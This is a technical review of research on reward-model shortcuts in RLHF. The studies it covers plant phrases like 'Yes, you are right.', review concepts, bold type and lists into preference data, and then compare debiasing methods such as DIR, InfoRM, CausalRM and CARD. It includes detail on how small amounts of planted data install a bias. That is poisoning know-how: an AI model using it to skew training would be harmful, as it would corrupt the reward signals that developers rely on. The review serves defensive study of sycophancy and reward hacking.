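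The measure is also very sensitive to small bonuses. Wang and colleagues set the initial coefficient on the drift penalty to 0.01. By the formula from the first section, a bonus of b makes a fully trained policy multiply the odds of the phrase by e^(b/0.01). If debiasing removed 95% of a bonus of 1.39, the remaining 0.07 would still multiply the odds by about a thousand. A policy that began with the phrase in 80% of responses would then use it in all 50 responses for 99% of prompts. The intermediate values in the table suggest that training stopped well short of this optimum, so those values depend on how long PPO ran as well as on the reward model.

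The order of the three results is better evidence than their exact values. The conditional penalty probably made the reward model favor the phrase less, because all three policies started from the same fine-tuned model and the gap between the standard and conditional versions is large, at 73 points. But Wang and colleagues give no spread for the three runs, and an average of 19.78% could come from one run at 59% and two at zero. They also repeated only the PPO stage, so the runs leave out variation from training the reward model.

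The unconditional penalty's weaker result is harder to explain, because by the arithmetic above it should push harder against the phrase than the conditional penalty does at the same λ. Wang and colleagues tried eight values of λ from 0 to 10 for each form but do not say which they used in this experiment, so the unconditional penalty may have had a smaller λ. They could have measured each reward model's bonus for the phrase directly, without involving a policy, by scoring the same responses with and without it.

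### Planting a concept by filtering reviews

The same paper also plants a shortcut by removing examples, without changing the text of those that remain. It uses restaurant reviews from Yelp, film reviews from IMDB and shoe reviews from Amazon, each labeled for three concepts, such as food, price and service for Yelp. Wang and colleagues filtered the reviews so that every positive one was linked to a given concept. They then turned each review into a preference pair. The prompt asks whether the review is positive or negative, the chosen response is the correct word, and the rejected response is the other word.

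In these pairs the concept is in the prompt, so both responses share it. A fixed bonus for mentioning food would cancel out of the score difference. To use the shortcut, the reward model has to combine the concept with the wording of the response, for example by scoring the word "positive" higher when the review mentions food. This makes it a prompt-dependent shortcut, unlike the stock phrases considered so far.

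It may also explain why the conditional penalty left less bias than the unconditional one for eight of the nine concepts. If every review that mentions food is positive, the shortcut raises the scores of the chosen responses to those reviews and lowers those of the rejected ones. The conditional penalty compares the chosen responses separately, so it captures the full rise. In the unconditional comparison, the rise and fall cancel on average, leaving only a wider spread of scores to penalise.

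Filtering gives the experimenter less control than inserting a phrase, because no one can delete "acting" from a film review and leave the rest intact, and reviewers who mention acting may differ from other reviewers in many ways. It is also not entirely clear which correlation Wang and colleagues created. They follow *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (2023), which kept only one sentiment among the reviews that mention a concept, so that a review that mentions food, for example, is always positive. But *Beyond Reward Hacking* describes data in which a review that doesn't mention food is always negative, and one that does could be either.

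The measured biases don't settle the matter. The bias score is positive if the model leans toward "positive" when the concept is present, and negative if it leans toward "negative". The 2023 recipe kept negative reviews for service and shoe size and positive ones for the other sentiment concepts. With the standard reward model, the scores for service and size were negative, at −15.54 and −4.05, but so were those for acting (−20.94) and shoe style (−10.16), which neither recipe predicts. For at least those two concepts, something other than the planted correlation must have caused the model's behavior.

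On Yelp, the conditional penalty looks excellent. For the price concept, the bias fell from 18.88 to 0.52, and accuracy on reviews that mention price rose from 71.47% to 99.04%. The IMDB results are much less flattering:

| IMDB concept | Reward model | Bias | Accuracy with the concept | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | Standard | 13.49 | 73.98% | 77.78% |
| | Conditional | 2.86 | 55.73% | 68.89% |
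| | Unconditional | 9.52 | 88.35% | 88.89% |
| Acting | Standard | −20.94 | 71.81% | 75.54% |
| | Conditional | −7.68 | 60.64% | 54.84% |
| | Unconditional | −13.24 | 86.17% | 89.52% |
| Comedy | Standard | 20.09 | 75.78% | 69.93% |
| | Conditional | 7.99 | 56.35% | 58.04% |
| | Unconditional | 12.41 | 89.45% | 85.31% |

Across the three concepts, the conditional penalty cut the average size of the bias from 18.2 to 6.2, but it also cut average accuracy on reviews with the concept from 73.9% to 57.6%. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy and no concept bias, so much of the reduction in bias may come from the classifier performing close to chance. The unconditional penalty reduced the bias less, to 11.7, but raised accuracy to 88.0%, which is clearly the better result on this dataset.

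Wang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off and leave it for future work. One possible cause is the penalty weight λ, which they set to 0.3 for the conditional form on IMDB and 0.1 on the other two datasets. The standard baseline was also surprisingly weak for such an easy task. Its accuracy on shoe reviews that don't mention style was 38.30%, which is below chance, so it is hard to attribute all the gains elsewhere to removing a shortcut.

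### Hiding the phrase from a second classifier

Li and colleagues' method, DIR (debiasing via information optimization), penalises mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another and is zero when they are independent. For marked pairs with α = 70% and evenly matched responses, the position of the phrase carries about 0.08 units of information about the label (in natural logarithms), out of a possible 0.69. The amount is zero at α = 50%, but it is the same at α = 30% as at 70%, because a phrase usually attached to the worse response is just as informative.

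Mutual information is hard to compute for the long vectors inside a language model, so Li and colleagues estimate an upper bound with a small classifier, which they call a debiasing head. Each training step works as follows:

1. The reward model turns each of the two responses into a vector, and DIR subtracts the rejected response's vector from the chosen one's.
2. The head receives this difference and tries to guess the pair's bias label. Li and colleagues train it to guess as well as it can.
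3. The penalty is the average log-probability that the head gives to the correct labels, minus the average that it gives to labels drawn from the whole batch.
4. They update the reward model to lower the Bradley-Terry loss plus λ times this penalty.

For example, suppose that half the pairs in a batch have each label. A head that gives 90% probability to every correct label has an average log-probability of −0.11 on the correct labels and −1.20 on labels from the whole batch, so the penalty is about 1.1. If the head can only guess at 50%, both averages are −0.69 and the penalty is zero. The reward model therefore has an incentive to remove every trace of the phrase that the head can use. (The printed formula has an extra minus sign that would reverse the effect, presumably a slip, since the surrounding text describes minimising the information.)

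The bias label describes the pair of responses. For length, it records whether the chosen response is the longer one. For the phrase, Li and colleagues call the two categories "sycophantic" and "in-sycophantic" but don't specify how they label pairs in which neither response has the phrase. When the phrase is planted, the label takes no extra work to obtain and contains no errors.

Always subtracting the rejected vector from the chosen one solves a problem in the method's stated objective. Taken literally, that objective requires predictions that carry no information about the phrase. At α = 70%, even a perfect predictor of human choices would fail, because the right answers are correlated with the phrase. With the order fixed, the head has to detect the phrase among pairs that all have the same label, where the experimenter placed it at random. A reward model that ignores the phrase can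 then reach a penalty of zero without losing accuracy. Wang and colleagues' conditional form achieves the same thing by splitting the responses into chosen and rejected.

The causal reward model groups responses by the spurious feature, so Li and colleagues are not quite right to criticise it for forcing chosen and rejected responses to have similar scores. But when 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses contain the phrase, the groups with and without it overlap so heavily with the chosen and rejected responses that the criticism applies to the unconditional form.

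### Nine settings on HelpSteer3

Li and colleagues planted the phrase in HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences covering many kinds of task. They marked 20%, 40% or 80% of the pairs and crossed these rates with alignments of 30%, 50% and 70%. On each of the nine datasets, they trained three reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: a standard one, one with DIR, and one with the method from *InfoRM*, which isn't told about the phrase. InfoRM compresses the model's internal representation with an information bottleneck, which keeps what helps to predict preferences and drops the rest. The grid doesn't compare DIR with the causal reward model, the other method that is told about the phrase, because the causal reward model's code isn't public.

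The test asks how often each reward model ranks the chosen response first when the phrase is on the rejected one. The figures in brackets are the author's own subtraction and show the change from accuracy on pairs without the phrase:

| γ | α | Standard | InfoRM (blind) | DIR (informed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 91.0 (+5.5) | 91.2 (+2.3) | 93.6 (+3.8) |
| 20% | 50% | 84.9 (−0.8) | 87.9 (−2.4) | 90.9 (+2.7) |
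| 20% | 70% | 83.1 (−2.1) | 86.6 (+0.6) | 85.1 (−2.4) |
| 40% | 30% | 88.9 (+2.9) | 90.3 (+2.2) | 93.9 (+6.5) |
| 40% | 50% | 84.8 (−2.2) | 88.3 (+0.6) | 89.1 (−0.7) |
| 40% | 70% | 82.6 (−1.8) | 87.2 (+0.9) | 88.6 (+1.2) |
| 80% | 30% | 90.7 (+8.4) | 91.9 (+2.4) | 92.2 (+4.2) |
| 80% | 50% | 85.3 (−1.0) | 87.5 (+1.2) | 90.3 (+4.1) |
| 80% | 70% | 79.7 (−6.7) | 84.0 (−2.4) | 86.2 (−1.0) |

The grid tests how the phrase's effect changes with α. At α = 70%, the ideal bonus is 0.85, so the phrase raises the rejected response's reward and accuracy should fall. At α = 30%, the bonus becomes a penalty of the same size, which lowers the rejected response's reward and makes the test easier than it would be without the phrase. High accuracy in these rows is therefore a sign of bias in the opposite direction.

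The setting α = 50%, where the ideal bonus is zero, serves as a control. Any change there must come from noise or from a preference about the phrase that the reward model didn't learn from the planted correlation. For the standard model, the three changes are −0.8, −2.2 and −1.0, so effects of a point or two elsewhere in the grid don't mean much.

α affects the standard model most clearly at γ = 80%, where the model's change falls from +8.4 to −1.0 to −6.7 as α rises. At γ = 40%, it does no worse at α = 70% than in the control. This fits the earlier suggestion that training at lower injection rates stopped before the bonus reached its full size.

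In the hardest setting, with γ = 80% and α = 70%, accuracy was 79.7% for the standard model, 84.0% for InfoRM and 86.2% for DIR. On pairs without the phrase, the figures were 86.4%, 86.4% and 87.2%, so DIR's advantage in this setting comes almost entirely from handling the phrase better. In other settings, more of the advantage comes from pairs without the phrase. Averaged over the grid, DIR and InfoRM were each more than two points more accurate than the standard model on those pairs.

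Li and colleagues report one figure per cell, with no repeated runs or error bars. The planted phrase shouldn't much affect accuracy on unmarked pairs, so the standard model's range on those pairs, 82.3% to 87.0%, gives a rough idea of the noise. Sampling error adds to this, with a standard error of 1.1 points for an accuracy of 86% on 1,000 pairs. DIR's 6.5-point lead over the standard model in the hardest setting is probably real, especially as DIR was ahead in all nine settings. Its 2.2-point lead over InfoRM is much less certain.

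Li and colleagues describe making two versions of one clean test set, with and without the phrase. If the versions were the same size, the overall accuracy, which is listed separately, would be halfway between the accuracies on the two versions. In about two thirds of the cells, it instead matches a mix in which the share of pairs with the phrase equals γ. The two accuracies may therefore come from different pairs, which would make the differences in brackets noisier. At γ = 40% and α = 50%, DIR's overall accuracy of 88.7% is lower than its accuracies on the two versions, 89.8% and 89.1%. No mix of the two can produce that, so at least one of the three numbers is probably wrong.

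### How much the label helped

A reward model that had learned to ignore the phrase would show changes near zero at every α. Averaging over the three injection rates gives:

| | α = 30% | α = 50% | α = 70% | Swing from 30% to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +5.6 | −1.3 | −3.5 | 9.1 |
| InfoRM | +2.3 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 2.6 |
| DIR | +4.8 | +2.0 | −0.7 | 5.6 |

By this measure, InfoRM, which isn't told about the phrase, did at least as well as DIR, which is. DIR nearly removed the harm at α = 70% but left most of the opposite bias at α = 30%, even though the phrase carries the same amount of information in both cases and the penalty should therefore have the same effect. DIR usually has the higher accuracy in this test, partly because its reward models are biased against the phrase, which raises their accuracy here. At γ = 80%, where planting has the strongest effect, the two methods'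 swings are almost equal, at 4.8 for InfoRM and 5.2 for DIR.

Many requests in a general dataset contain no claim for a response to agree with, and "Yes, you are right." is a strange way to begin a piece of code, so a sensible reward model might penalize the phrase slightly. If so, the correct bonus is slightly below zero, and DIR's average of +2.0 in the control setting would be a good result. The experiment can't distinguish this from overcorrection, because its design treats the phrase as having no effect on quality.

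Adding a second penalty also weakened DIR's effect on the phrase. Li and colleagues trained versions with two debiasing heads, one for the phrase and one for length, at α = 70%. At γ = 40%, accuracy on pairs with the phrase on the rejected response was 88.6% with one head and 84.4% with two. The two-headed model was 2.0 points less accurate on these pairs than on unmarked pairs, about the same drop as for the standard model (1.8 points). At γ = 80%, the second head lowered accuracy on these pairs by only 1.1 points. Li and colleagues kept the weight λ at 1 for both heads, a value they had chosen in their length experiments, and tuning the weights separately might have helped.

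InfoRM's result is more surprising because nothing in its objective singles out the phrase. Li and colleagues also argue that general compression can't guarantee the removal of a particular bias. A bottleneck should keep any feature that predicts the label well enough to justify storing it. At α = 70%, the phrase provides at most about 0.02 units of information per pair when γ is 20%, 0.03 when it is 40% and 0.07 when it is 80%. Perhaps InfoRM discarded the phrase at the two lower rates because it provided so little information, and kept part of it at the highest. The changes of +0.6, +0.9 and −2.4 fit this pattern, although differences that small could also be noise. If this explanation is right, compression protects best against weak shortcuts and would fail against a phrase that predicts the label nearly every time.

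## Methods that must find the planted feature without being told

InfoRM reduced the effect of a planted phrase by compressing the reward model's internal representation, without being told what to remove. Two other methods split the representation into a part that should determine the reward and a part that should not. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this without a label for the spurious feature. Ng and colleagues give conditions under which the split is possible with or without such a label, but all their experiments used one.

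### Two vectors and a reversed gradient

In an ordinary reward model, a language model summarises the prompt and response in one vector h, and a linear layer turns h into a reward. CausalRM, a method from Yang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind the 2022 image experiments), computes two smaller vectors from h and passes only the first to the reward layer. The first, z^c, has 128 numbers and is meant to hold causal factors, such as whether the answer is correct. The second, z^nc, has 512 numbers and is meant to hold everything irrelevant to the reward, such as length or stock phrasing.

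This structure alone doesn't determine which information goes into which vector. Training therefore minimises a sum of several terms:

loss = preference loss + 0.001 × (KL of z^c + KL of z^nc) + 0.001 × reconstruction error − 0.05 × adversary's loss.

The preference loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, computed from z^c. The model draws each vector from a normal distribution that depends on h. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) terms measure how far that distribution is from a standard normal, and so penalize storing information about h in the vectors. The reconstruction error is the squared distance between h and a copy of h that a linear layer rebuilds from both vectors. It penalizes vectors that hold too little information to rebuild h.

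The adversary is another linear layer, trained to predict from z^nc alone which response people chose. Training lowers the adversary's loss by changing the adversary's weights, and raises it by changing the rest of the network. A gradient reversal layer does both in one pass. It passes z^nc to the adversary unchanged, then flips the sign of the gradient on the way back. If this succeeds, the adversary can do no better than chance, and its loss is 0.69.

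### Where the objective puts the phrase

By this report's own analysis, the adversarial, preference and reconstruction terms of this objective all favor putting a planted phrase in z^c, where the reward layer can use it. The phrase predicts the label, so if z^nc contains it, the adversary can use it, which raises the total loss. If z^c contains it, the preference loss falls. The reconstruction term requires the phrase to be in at least one of the two. The KL term on z^c discourages putting the phrase there, but it has a small weight and penalizes encoding quality just as much.

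CausalRM is supposed to make the reward independent of spurious features, which requires z^c to contain no information about the phrase. But the adversary instead checks that z^nc contains no information about people's preferences, so a network that optimised this objective perfectly would still learn nearly the full bonus for the phrase.

In practice, training may remove the phrase in another way. The reversed gradient passes through z^nc into h and the language model that produces h, and Yang and colleagues fine-tune all of these. A linear adversary will probably learn to use a fixed opening phrase sooner than accuracy or tact, so the reversed gradient would weaken the phrase in h itself, before the model computes z^c. If this is right, CausalRM works when a shortcut is easier to read from the representation than quality is.

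The team's ablations are consistent with this explanation. On pairs from the same source as the training data, with the phrase planted, full CausalRM was 70.6% accurate. Removing the adversary lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, removing the KL term on z^c lowered it by only 0.5, and removing the KL term on z^nc lowered it by 6.7. The reward layer does not take z^nc as input, so that last effect must come through the shared language model.

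### One phrase, planted three times

The test reuses RRM's phrase, "Sure, here is the response:". Yang and colleagues call it sycophantic, although it only announces an answer. They planted it in the training data as well as the test data:

1. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba, on conversations in which 80% of the assistant's messages began with the phrase.
2. Starting from this model, they trained reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF pairs, with the phrase on 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses.
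3. They tested the reward models on pairs where chosen and rejected responses each had a 30% chance of getting the phrase.

If the draws for the two responses were independent, as the description suggests, the ideal bonus is 2.77.

Besides InfoRM, the blind baselines include GoalRM, which adds an objective that contrasts preferred and rejected responses. Two informed methods received the phrase as a known spurious feature. One is the MMD penalty from *Beyond Reward Hacking*. The other is ODIN, designed for length, which learns separate scores for quality and for the unwanted feature. The changes compare each method with its own version trained and tested without the phrase:

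| Reward model | Told about the phrase | Accuracy on HH-RLHF | Change | Accuracy on four other benchmarks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | no | 59.2% | −11.4 | 53.9% | −5.8 |
| GoalRM | no | 62.2% | −8.9 | 56.9% | −3.8 |
| InfoRM | no | 66.8% | −4.0 | 57.3% | −2.5 |
| ODIN | yes | 66.7% | not given | 57.5% | not given |
| MMD penalty | yes | 67.1% | not given | 57.9% | not given |
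| CausalRM | no | 70.6% | −1.7 | 61.2% | −1.1 |

CausalRM beat the better of the two informed methods by 3.5 points on HH-RLHF and 3.3 on the other benchmarks. Some of this lead may be unrelated to the planted phrase, because CausalRM was already 1.7 and 2.6 points more accurate than the standard model on clean data. There are no clean-data figures for ODIN or the MMD penalty on these tasks. Yang and colleagues also don't report the strength of the MMD penalty or whether they used its conditional form, and both choices made a large difference in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The comparison therefore shows that a blind method can do well here, but it's weak evidence that blind methods are better than well-tuned informed ones.

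InfoRM's result counts against the previous section's suggestion that compression discards a phrase only when it carries little information about the label. When responses are evenly matched, the phrase used here provides about 0.32 units of information per pair, compared with at most 0.07 in Li and colleagues' experiments, yet InfoRM lost far less accuracy than the standard model.

### What a balanced test can hide

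The third step makes the test less sensitive than it looks. With independent draws, the phrase is only on the chosen response in 21% of pairs, only on the rejected response in another 21%, and on both or neither in 58%. A bonus for the phrase raises accuracy in the first group and lowers it in the second, so the two effects partly cancel.

Even if the phrase decided every pair in which it appears once, accuracy would fall by only

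0.42 × (accuracy without the phrase − 50%).

For the standard model, which was 70.6% accurate on clean HH-RLHF pairs, the limit is 8.7 points, but the measured drop was 11.4. If the bonus is fixed and the model's confident predictions are right at least as often as they are wrong, as the limit assumes, then training with the planted phrase must also have lowered accuracy by at least 4.7 points on pairs where the phrase gives no advantage. Fine-tuning on the phrase may have damaged the language model, or the phrase may have explained so many labels that the reward model learned less about quality.

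Small drops are just as hard to interpret. Suppose that CausalRM's score differences follow a normal distribution and that its drop of 1.7 points comes entirely from a bonus for the phrase. The model would then be about 90% accurate with the phrase on the chosen response and 47% accurate with it on the rejected one, and the gain and loss would mostly cancel in the average. A slight general loss of quality, with no bonus, could cause the same drop. Li and colleagues avoided the cancellation by putting the phrase only on rejected responses.

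### Length, which nobody planted

In the length experiment, Yang and colleagues didn't plant a feature. They trained on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to math problems without changing the solutions' lengths, and specified length as the known spurious feature for ODIN and the MMD penalty. Accuracy on problems from the same sources as the training data was 67.9% for the standard model, 68.8% for ODIN, 69.3% for the MMD penalty and 70.1% for CausalRM. On five other math benchmarks, accuracy was 83.0%, 83.2%, 83.6% and 85.6%, in the same order.

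To measure sensitivity to length, they grouped the correct solutions by length and compared the groups' average rewards. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for the MMD penalty and 0.12 for ODIN. But the solutions answer different problems, and the Bradley-Terry loss does not constrain how scores for one prompt compare with scores for another. Longer solutions probably belong to harder problems, where a reward model should be less confident that a solution is correct. That could explain why the blind baselines scored long solutions lower, the opposite of the usual length bias.

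Another experiment in the paper avoids this problem by changing only the final answer in a correct solution to a wrong one. CausalRM's reward fell in 86.1% of cases, against 65.0% for the standard model and 29.1% for InfoRM, so its robustness doesn't come from ignoring the response. Deleting only the planted phrase from a response would have directly measured the reward bonus for the phrase, but the paper doesn't report this test.

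### Recovering the bias-free part with a label

Ng and colleagues start from an assumption about how texts arise. A prompt and response together form a text T, produced from hidden variables Z by an invertible function:

T = g(Z), with Z_i = f_i(parents of Z_i, noise).

The parents of a variable are the other hidden variables that directly cause it. An observed label S represents the spurious feature, such as the response's length or whether it contains a particular phrase. The hidden variables that depend on S form the spurious part, Z_S, and those independent of S form the bias-free part, Z_C.

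The aim is to learn a vector Ẑ_C that equals φ(Z_C) for some invertible function φ. Such a vector contains all the information in Z_C and nothing else. The theorem says that a model that matches the true distribution and has this structure will find it, under one main condition. Take any set A of values of Z with nonzero volume for which membership depends on the spurious part. Then there must be two values of the label, s₁ and s₂, such that

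P(Z in A | S = s₁) ≠ P(Z in A | S = s₂).

The proof is by contradiction. The learned vector must have the same distribution for every value of S. If the vector depended on Z_S, some event involving it would correspond to a set A of this kind, and the event's probability would change with S.

Ng and colleagues say that two values of S are enough, while an earlier theorem needed 2n + 1 for n spurious variables. But the condition is very hard to meet with only two values, as an example constructed for this report shows. Suppose there is one spurious variable, normal with variance 1, whose mean is 0 when the phrase is absent and 1 when it is present. The variable has a 34% probability of lying between 0 and 1 in both cases. The condition fails because this event depends on the spurious variable but is equally likely with or without the phrase. More values of S rule out more such coincidences,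 which is a reason to plant length rather than a phrase that is either present or absent.

CARD, the method built on this theory, has two stages. First, a variational autoencoder learns to rebuild each text from Ẑ_C and Ẑ_S, with a penalty on any dependence between Ẑ_C and the label S. CARD then trains an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model on Ẑ_C alone. The first stage needs S, so CARD as tested is an informed method.

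### Labelers with different biases

A second theorem drops the label and uses differences between the people who compare responses. Labeler k gives the reward

R_k = W_k Z_k + noise,

where Z_k contains only the hidden variables that matter to that labeler, and W_k holds their weights. Suppose one labeler cares about accuracy and length, and another about accuracy and formatting. Accuracy is the only variable they share.

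Ng and colleagues prove that the shared variables can be recovered, again up to an invertible function. The proof requires the hidden variables to vary in enough independent directions. The labelers' weights must do the same, which takes at least as many labelers as hidden variables. The proof also requires that the weights don't cancel each other by coincidence, that each labeler's reward distribution determines its parameters, and that the learned model uses no more variables than the true one.

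The shared variables equal the bias-free ones if two conditions also hold: every labeler cares about every bias-free variable, and no spurious variable influences every labeler. If every labeler preferred long answers, length would be indistinguishable from a real component of quality. The paper doesn't test any of this, since all its experiments use the version with a label.

### How far the recovered part resembles the true one

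In the synthetic experiment, the true variables are known. Ng and colleagues generated random causal graphs and passed the hidden variables through a small neural network to produce the observed data. The label S had two values, with 20,000 samples for each. They predicted the true Z_C from the learned one and vice versa, and the two R² scores averaged 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect match.

The team attributes the gap to imperfect optimisation and limited data. The average also mixes two kinds of error. The learned vector may contain spurious information if the true Z_C doesn't fully predict it, and it has lost useful information if it doesn't fully predict the true Z_C. The first error matters more for debiasing, and separate scores would have shown its size.

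The text experiments again plant "Yes, you are right.", but more carefully than Wang and colleagues did. The phrase is added to the start of the chosen response with 80% probability when the user guesses correctly, and to the start of the rejected response with 20% probability when the user guesses wrongly. It therefore only opens responses that agree with the user. If both kinds of prompt are equally common, γ is 50%, α is 80%, and the ideal bonus is 1.39.

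At test time, α ranges from 80% down to 10% in steps of ten points, so the shift from training ranges from 0 to 70 points. CARD stayed within 5 points of an oracle, a reward model trained without the phrase. The ordinary reward model was sometimes more than 15 points away from it. In a second experiment, positive shoe reviews in the training data mention color and negative ones mention size, and the test data gradually weakens and then reverses that link. These are the lowest accuracies at any level of shift, averaged over eight trials:

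| Reward model | Planted phrase | Review concepts |
|---|---|---|
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| Wang and colleagues' causal reward model | 54% | 34% |
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

CARD is the only trained model that beats random scores in both columns, but its accuracy is modest. It stayed within 5 points of the oracle, so the oracle scored at most about 68% at that level of shift. All the text models were built on BERT, a small language model from 2018, so the results may not hold for the much larger models that developers now use.

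An ablation on the shoe reviews trained separate reward models on each part of the representation:

| Trained on | Lowest accuracy | Average concept bias |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-free part | 60% | 0.15 |
| Spurious part | 53% | 0.40 |
| Both | 55% | 0.42 |

Dropping the spurious part cut the bias by almost two thirds, which is good evidence that the split does something useful. Dropping it contributed much less to the gain in accuracy. The ordinary reward model's lowest accuracy was 31%, and the reward model trained on both parts reached 55%. So 24 points of CARD's 29-point gain came from replacing BERT's representation with the autoencoder's, and 5 came from discarding the spurious part.

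The spurious part must also contain some information about whether the review is positive, in addition to the concept. A reward model that used only whether a review mentions color or size should fall far below 50% accuracy when the link reverses, but the lowest accuracy with the spurious part was 53%.

### What can replace the missing label

Liu and colleagues' Proposition 3.1 showed that preference data alone can't always separate an artifact from a cause. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove a related result for data divided into parts, called environments, where spurious correlations change from one environment to another but causal ones stay the same. They show that when the environments aren't labeled, no method can learn the stable features unless it has further information or built-in assumptions.

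For example, suppose a phrase has α = 90% in one dataset and 60% in another, with equal numbers of marked pairs. The ideal bonus is 2.20 in the first and 0.41 in the second, while the effect of accuracy is the same in both. The difference in the bonus identifies the phrase as unstable. In the combined data, α is 75%, the bonus is 1.10, and the phrase looks no different from a real preference.

Yang and colleagues prove an identifiability theorem for CausalRM that relies on environments of this kind and requires the learned z^c to have the same distribution in all of them. But CausalRM's loss has no term for environments, and the experiment planted the phrase at the same rates throughout the preference data. The theorem also assumes that once quality is known, the spurious feature gives no further information about the label. Planting a phrase after labeling deliberately breaks this assumption.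 The theorem therefore can't explain CausalRM's success on the planted test.

Crome needs no list of spurious features. Its extra information comes from a language model, which Srivastava and colleagues ask to name the qualities that make an answer good. Kobalczyk and Van Der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, recommend collecting new data through targeted interventions because of the limits of observational preference data.

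The table compares how well a planted phrase and length meet each assumption:

| Assumption | Planted phrase | Length |
|---|---|---|
| A label captures the feature (CARD as tested) | Yes, but with only two values | Yes, with many values |
| The correlation differs between known environments (CausalRM's theorem) | Only if the experimenter varies α | Plausible, if data sources differ |
| Some labelers don't share the bias (CARD's theorem without a label) | Only if the experimenter leaves some labelers' data unmarked | Only if some labelers ignore length |
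| The feature is easier to read than quality (the explanation suggested here for CausalRM) | Very likely | Likely, but removing it may also remove detail |

Both theories assume that the spurious and useful parts of a response are distinct, which holds much better for a phrase than for length. The assumptions about environments and labelers are harder to meet with a phrase than with length, because the usual way of planting applies the same α to everyone's data. Experimenters could easily change this, for example by planting the phrase in only half of the labelers' data, which would fairly test CARD's so far untested theorem.

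### Choosing settings can reveal the phrase

Someone has to choose a blind method's settings. Suppose a developer who doesn't know about the phrase compares settings by their accuracy on held-out planted training pairs. With the rates that Yang and colleagues used, 64% of those pairs have the phrase only on the chosen response and 4% only on the rejected one. A reward model that is 71% accurate on quality would score about 71% if it ignored the phrase, and 87% if it picked the response with the phrase whenever only one had it. The developer would therefore choose the settings that make the model rely most on the phrase.

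To choose a method's settings well, the developer needs pairs in which the planted phrase doesn't predict the label. Anyone who builds such pairs for this purpose has to know about the phrase, so tuning on them gives the method information about it, even if the training loss never uses a label for the phrase. The same happens if researchers keep or drop parts of a method according to its score on the planted test.

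Yang and colleagues report how CausalRM's accuracy changes with each of its five coefficients on the same seven math benchmarks they use to evaluate it. Accuracy peaks near the values they chose, and they describe no separate data for choosing them. The math benchmarks contain no planted phrase, and the dialogue experiments used the same settings, so any benefit from tuning on the benchmarks probably helped the math results more than the phrase test.

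In the CARD experiments, the leak favored a competing method, by Wang and colleagues, because Ng and colleagues gave it whichever penalty strength performed best among 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. For the planted phrase this was 100, the largest value they tried, so an even stronger penalty might have narrowed CARD's lead.

One way to prevent such leaks is to choose all settings using one marker and report results on a different kind of marker, such as an emoji at the end of a response. The settings could still be tuned to markers in general, but not to the one used in the test.

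## Bold type and lists planted in about one pair in a hundred

A sentence like "Yes, you are right." is so rare in ordinary training data that an experimenter can treat every occurrence as planted. Bold type and lists are harder to control, because ordinary responses already contain them and readers often have good reasons to like them. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) planted a preference for both. The planted examples made up only about 0.7% of the data for bold type and 1.4% for lists, far less than in the experiments described so far, but the reward model still learned a strong bias.

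### How much ordinary data favors formatting

The researchers built on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 64,000 prompts, each with four responses rated by GPT-4. In a version with one pair per prompt, lists appear in 34.5% of preferred responses and 27.9% of rejected ones, and bold type appears in 3.2% and 2.6%. If the formats of the two responses were independent, α would be about 58% for lists and 55% for bold type, and the matching bonuses would be 0.31 and 0.19 (the author's own arithmetic). Some of that bonus is deserved, since a numbered recipe is easier to follow than the same steps in one paragraph.

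To measure bias in existing models, Zhang and colleagues took 200 responses with each format, removed the format, and compared each model's judgments of the two versions. FsfairX, a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on 700,000 ordinary pairs, preferred the bold version 95.5% of the time and the list version 68.5% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a judge, preferred the bold version 89.5% of the time and the list version 75.8% of the time. In one example, GPT-4 ranked a plain solution to a trigonometry problem below a slightly more rigorous one, but reversed the ranking when the plain solution had bold type added.

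These win rates measure how consistent the bonus is, not how large it is. A win rate of 88% means that bold type raised the score of 88% of the responses and lowered the score of the rest. If a reward model added 0.01 points for bold type to every response, the bold version would win every time. A rate of 50% could mean either no effect or large effects in both directions.

### Adding pairs with identical content

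For the planting experiment, Zhang and colleagues took 71,600 pairs of UltraFeedback responses whose ratings differed by more than 1 point. They also deleted every example that contained the format under study. They then added pairs made like the test pairs, labeling the formatted version as preferred and the stripped version as rejected, although no person or judge had expressed that preference. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the mixture for one epoch.

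The numbers of pairs below are the author's own conversion, taking the percentages as shares of 71,600. The first and last rows each describe a single reward model. In the other rows, the bold and list win rates come from separate reward models:

| Pairs added | Number | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 100 | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 251 | 66.0% | 74.0% |
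| 0.70% | 501 | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 1,002 | not given | 79.5% |
| 0.70% bold and 1.40% list | 1,503 | 83.0% | 80.0% |

It isn't clear whether the 71,600 pairs were counted before or after the deletion. In a later experiment, deleting all pairs with bold type or lists removed 57% of the data. If 71,600 is the count before deletion and the same share was removed here, the percentages might refer to about 31,000 pairs, and 0.70% would be only about 216 pairs.

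With 200 test pairs, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 points. The jump from 51.0% to 71.5% after about 100 list pairs is far too large to be sampling error, but the differences among the three largest list doses could easily be noise. Bold type took more pairs to learn but ended with a higher win rate. Zhang and colleagues found that bold type tends to dominate when both formats have equal shares, so they used twice as many list pairs in the combined set.

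The test pairs come from the same procedure as the planted pairs, so a high win rate shows that the bias generalises to similar pairs. It is weaker evidence that the bias extends to formatting in other kinds of text.

### Why a few hundred pairs are enough

Under the account in the first section, the log-odds that a marked response is chosen equal its margin plus the marker's bonus. In these planted pairs the two responses have the same content, so the margin is close to zero and only formatting can explain the label. The formatted version always wins, so α is 1 and the ideal bonus has no finite value. The other roughly 71,000 pairs don't counteract this, because pairs without formatting provide no evidence about the bonus.

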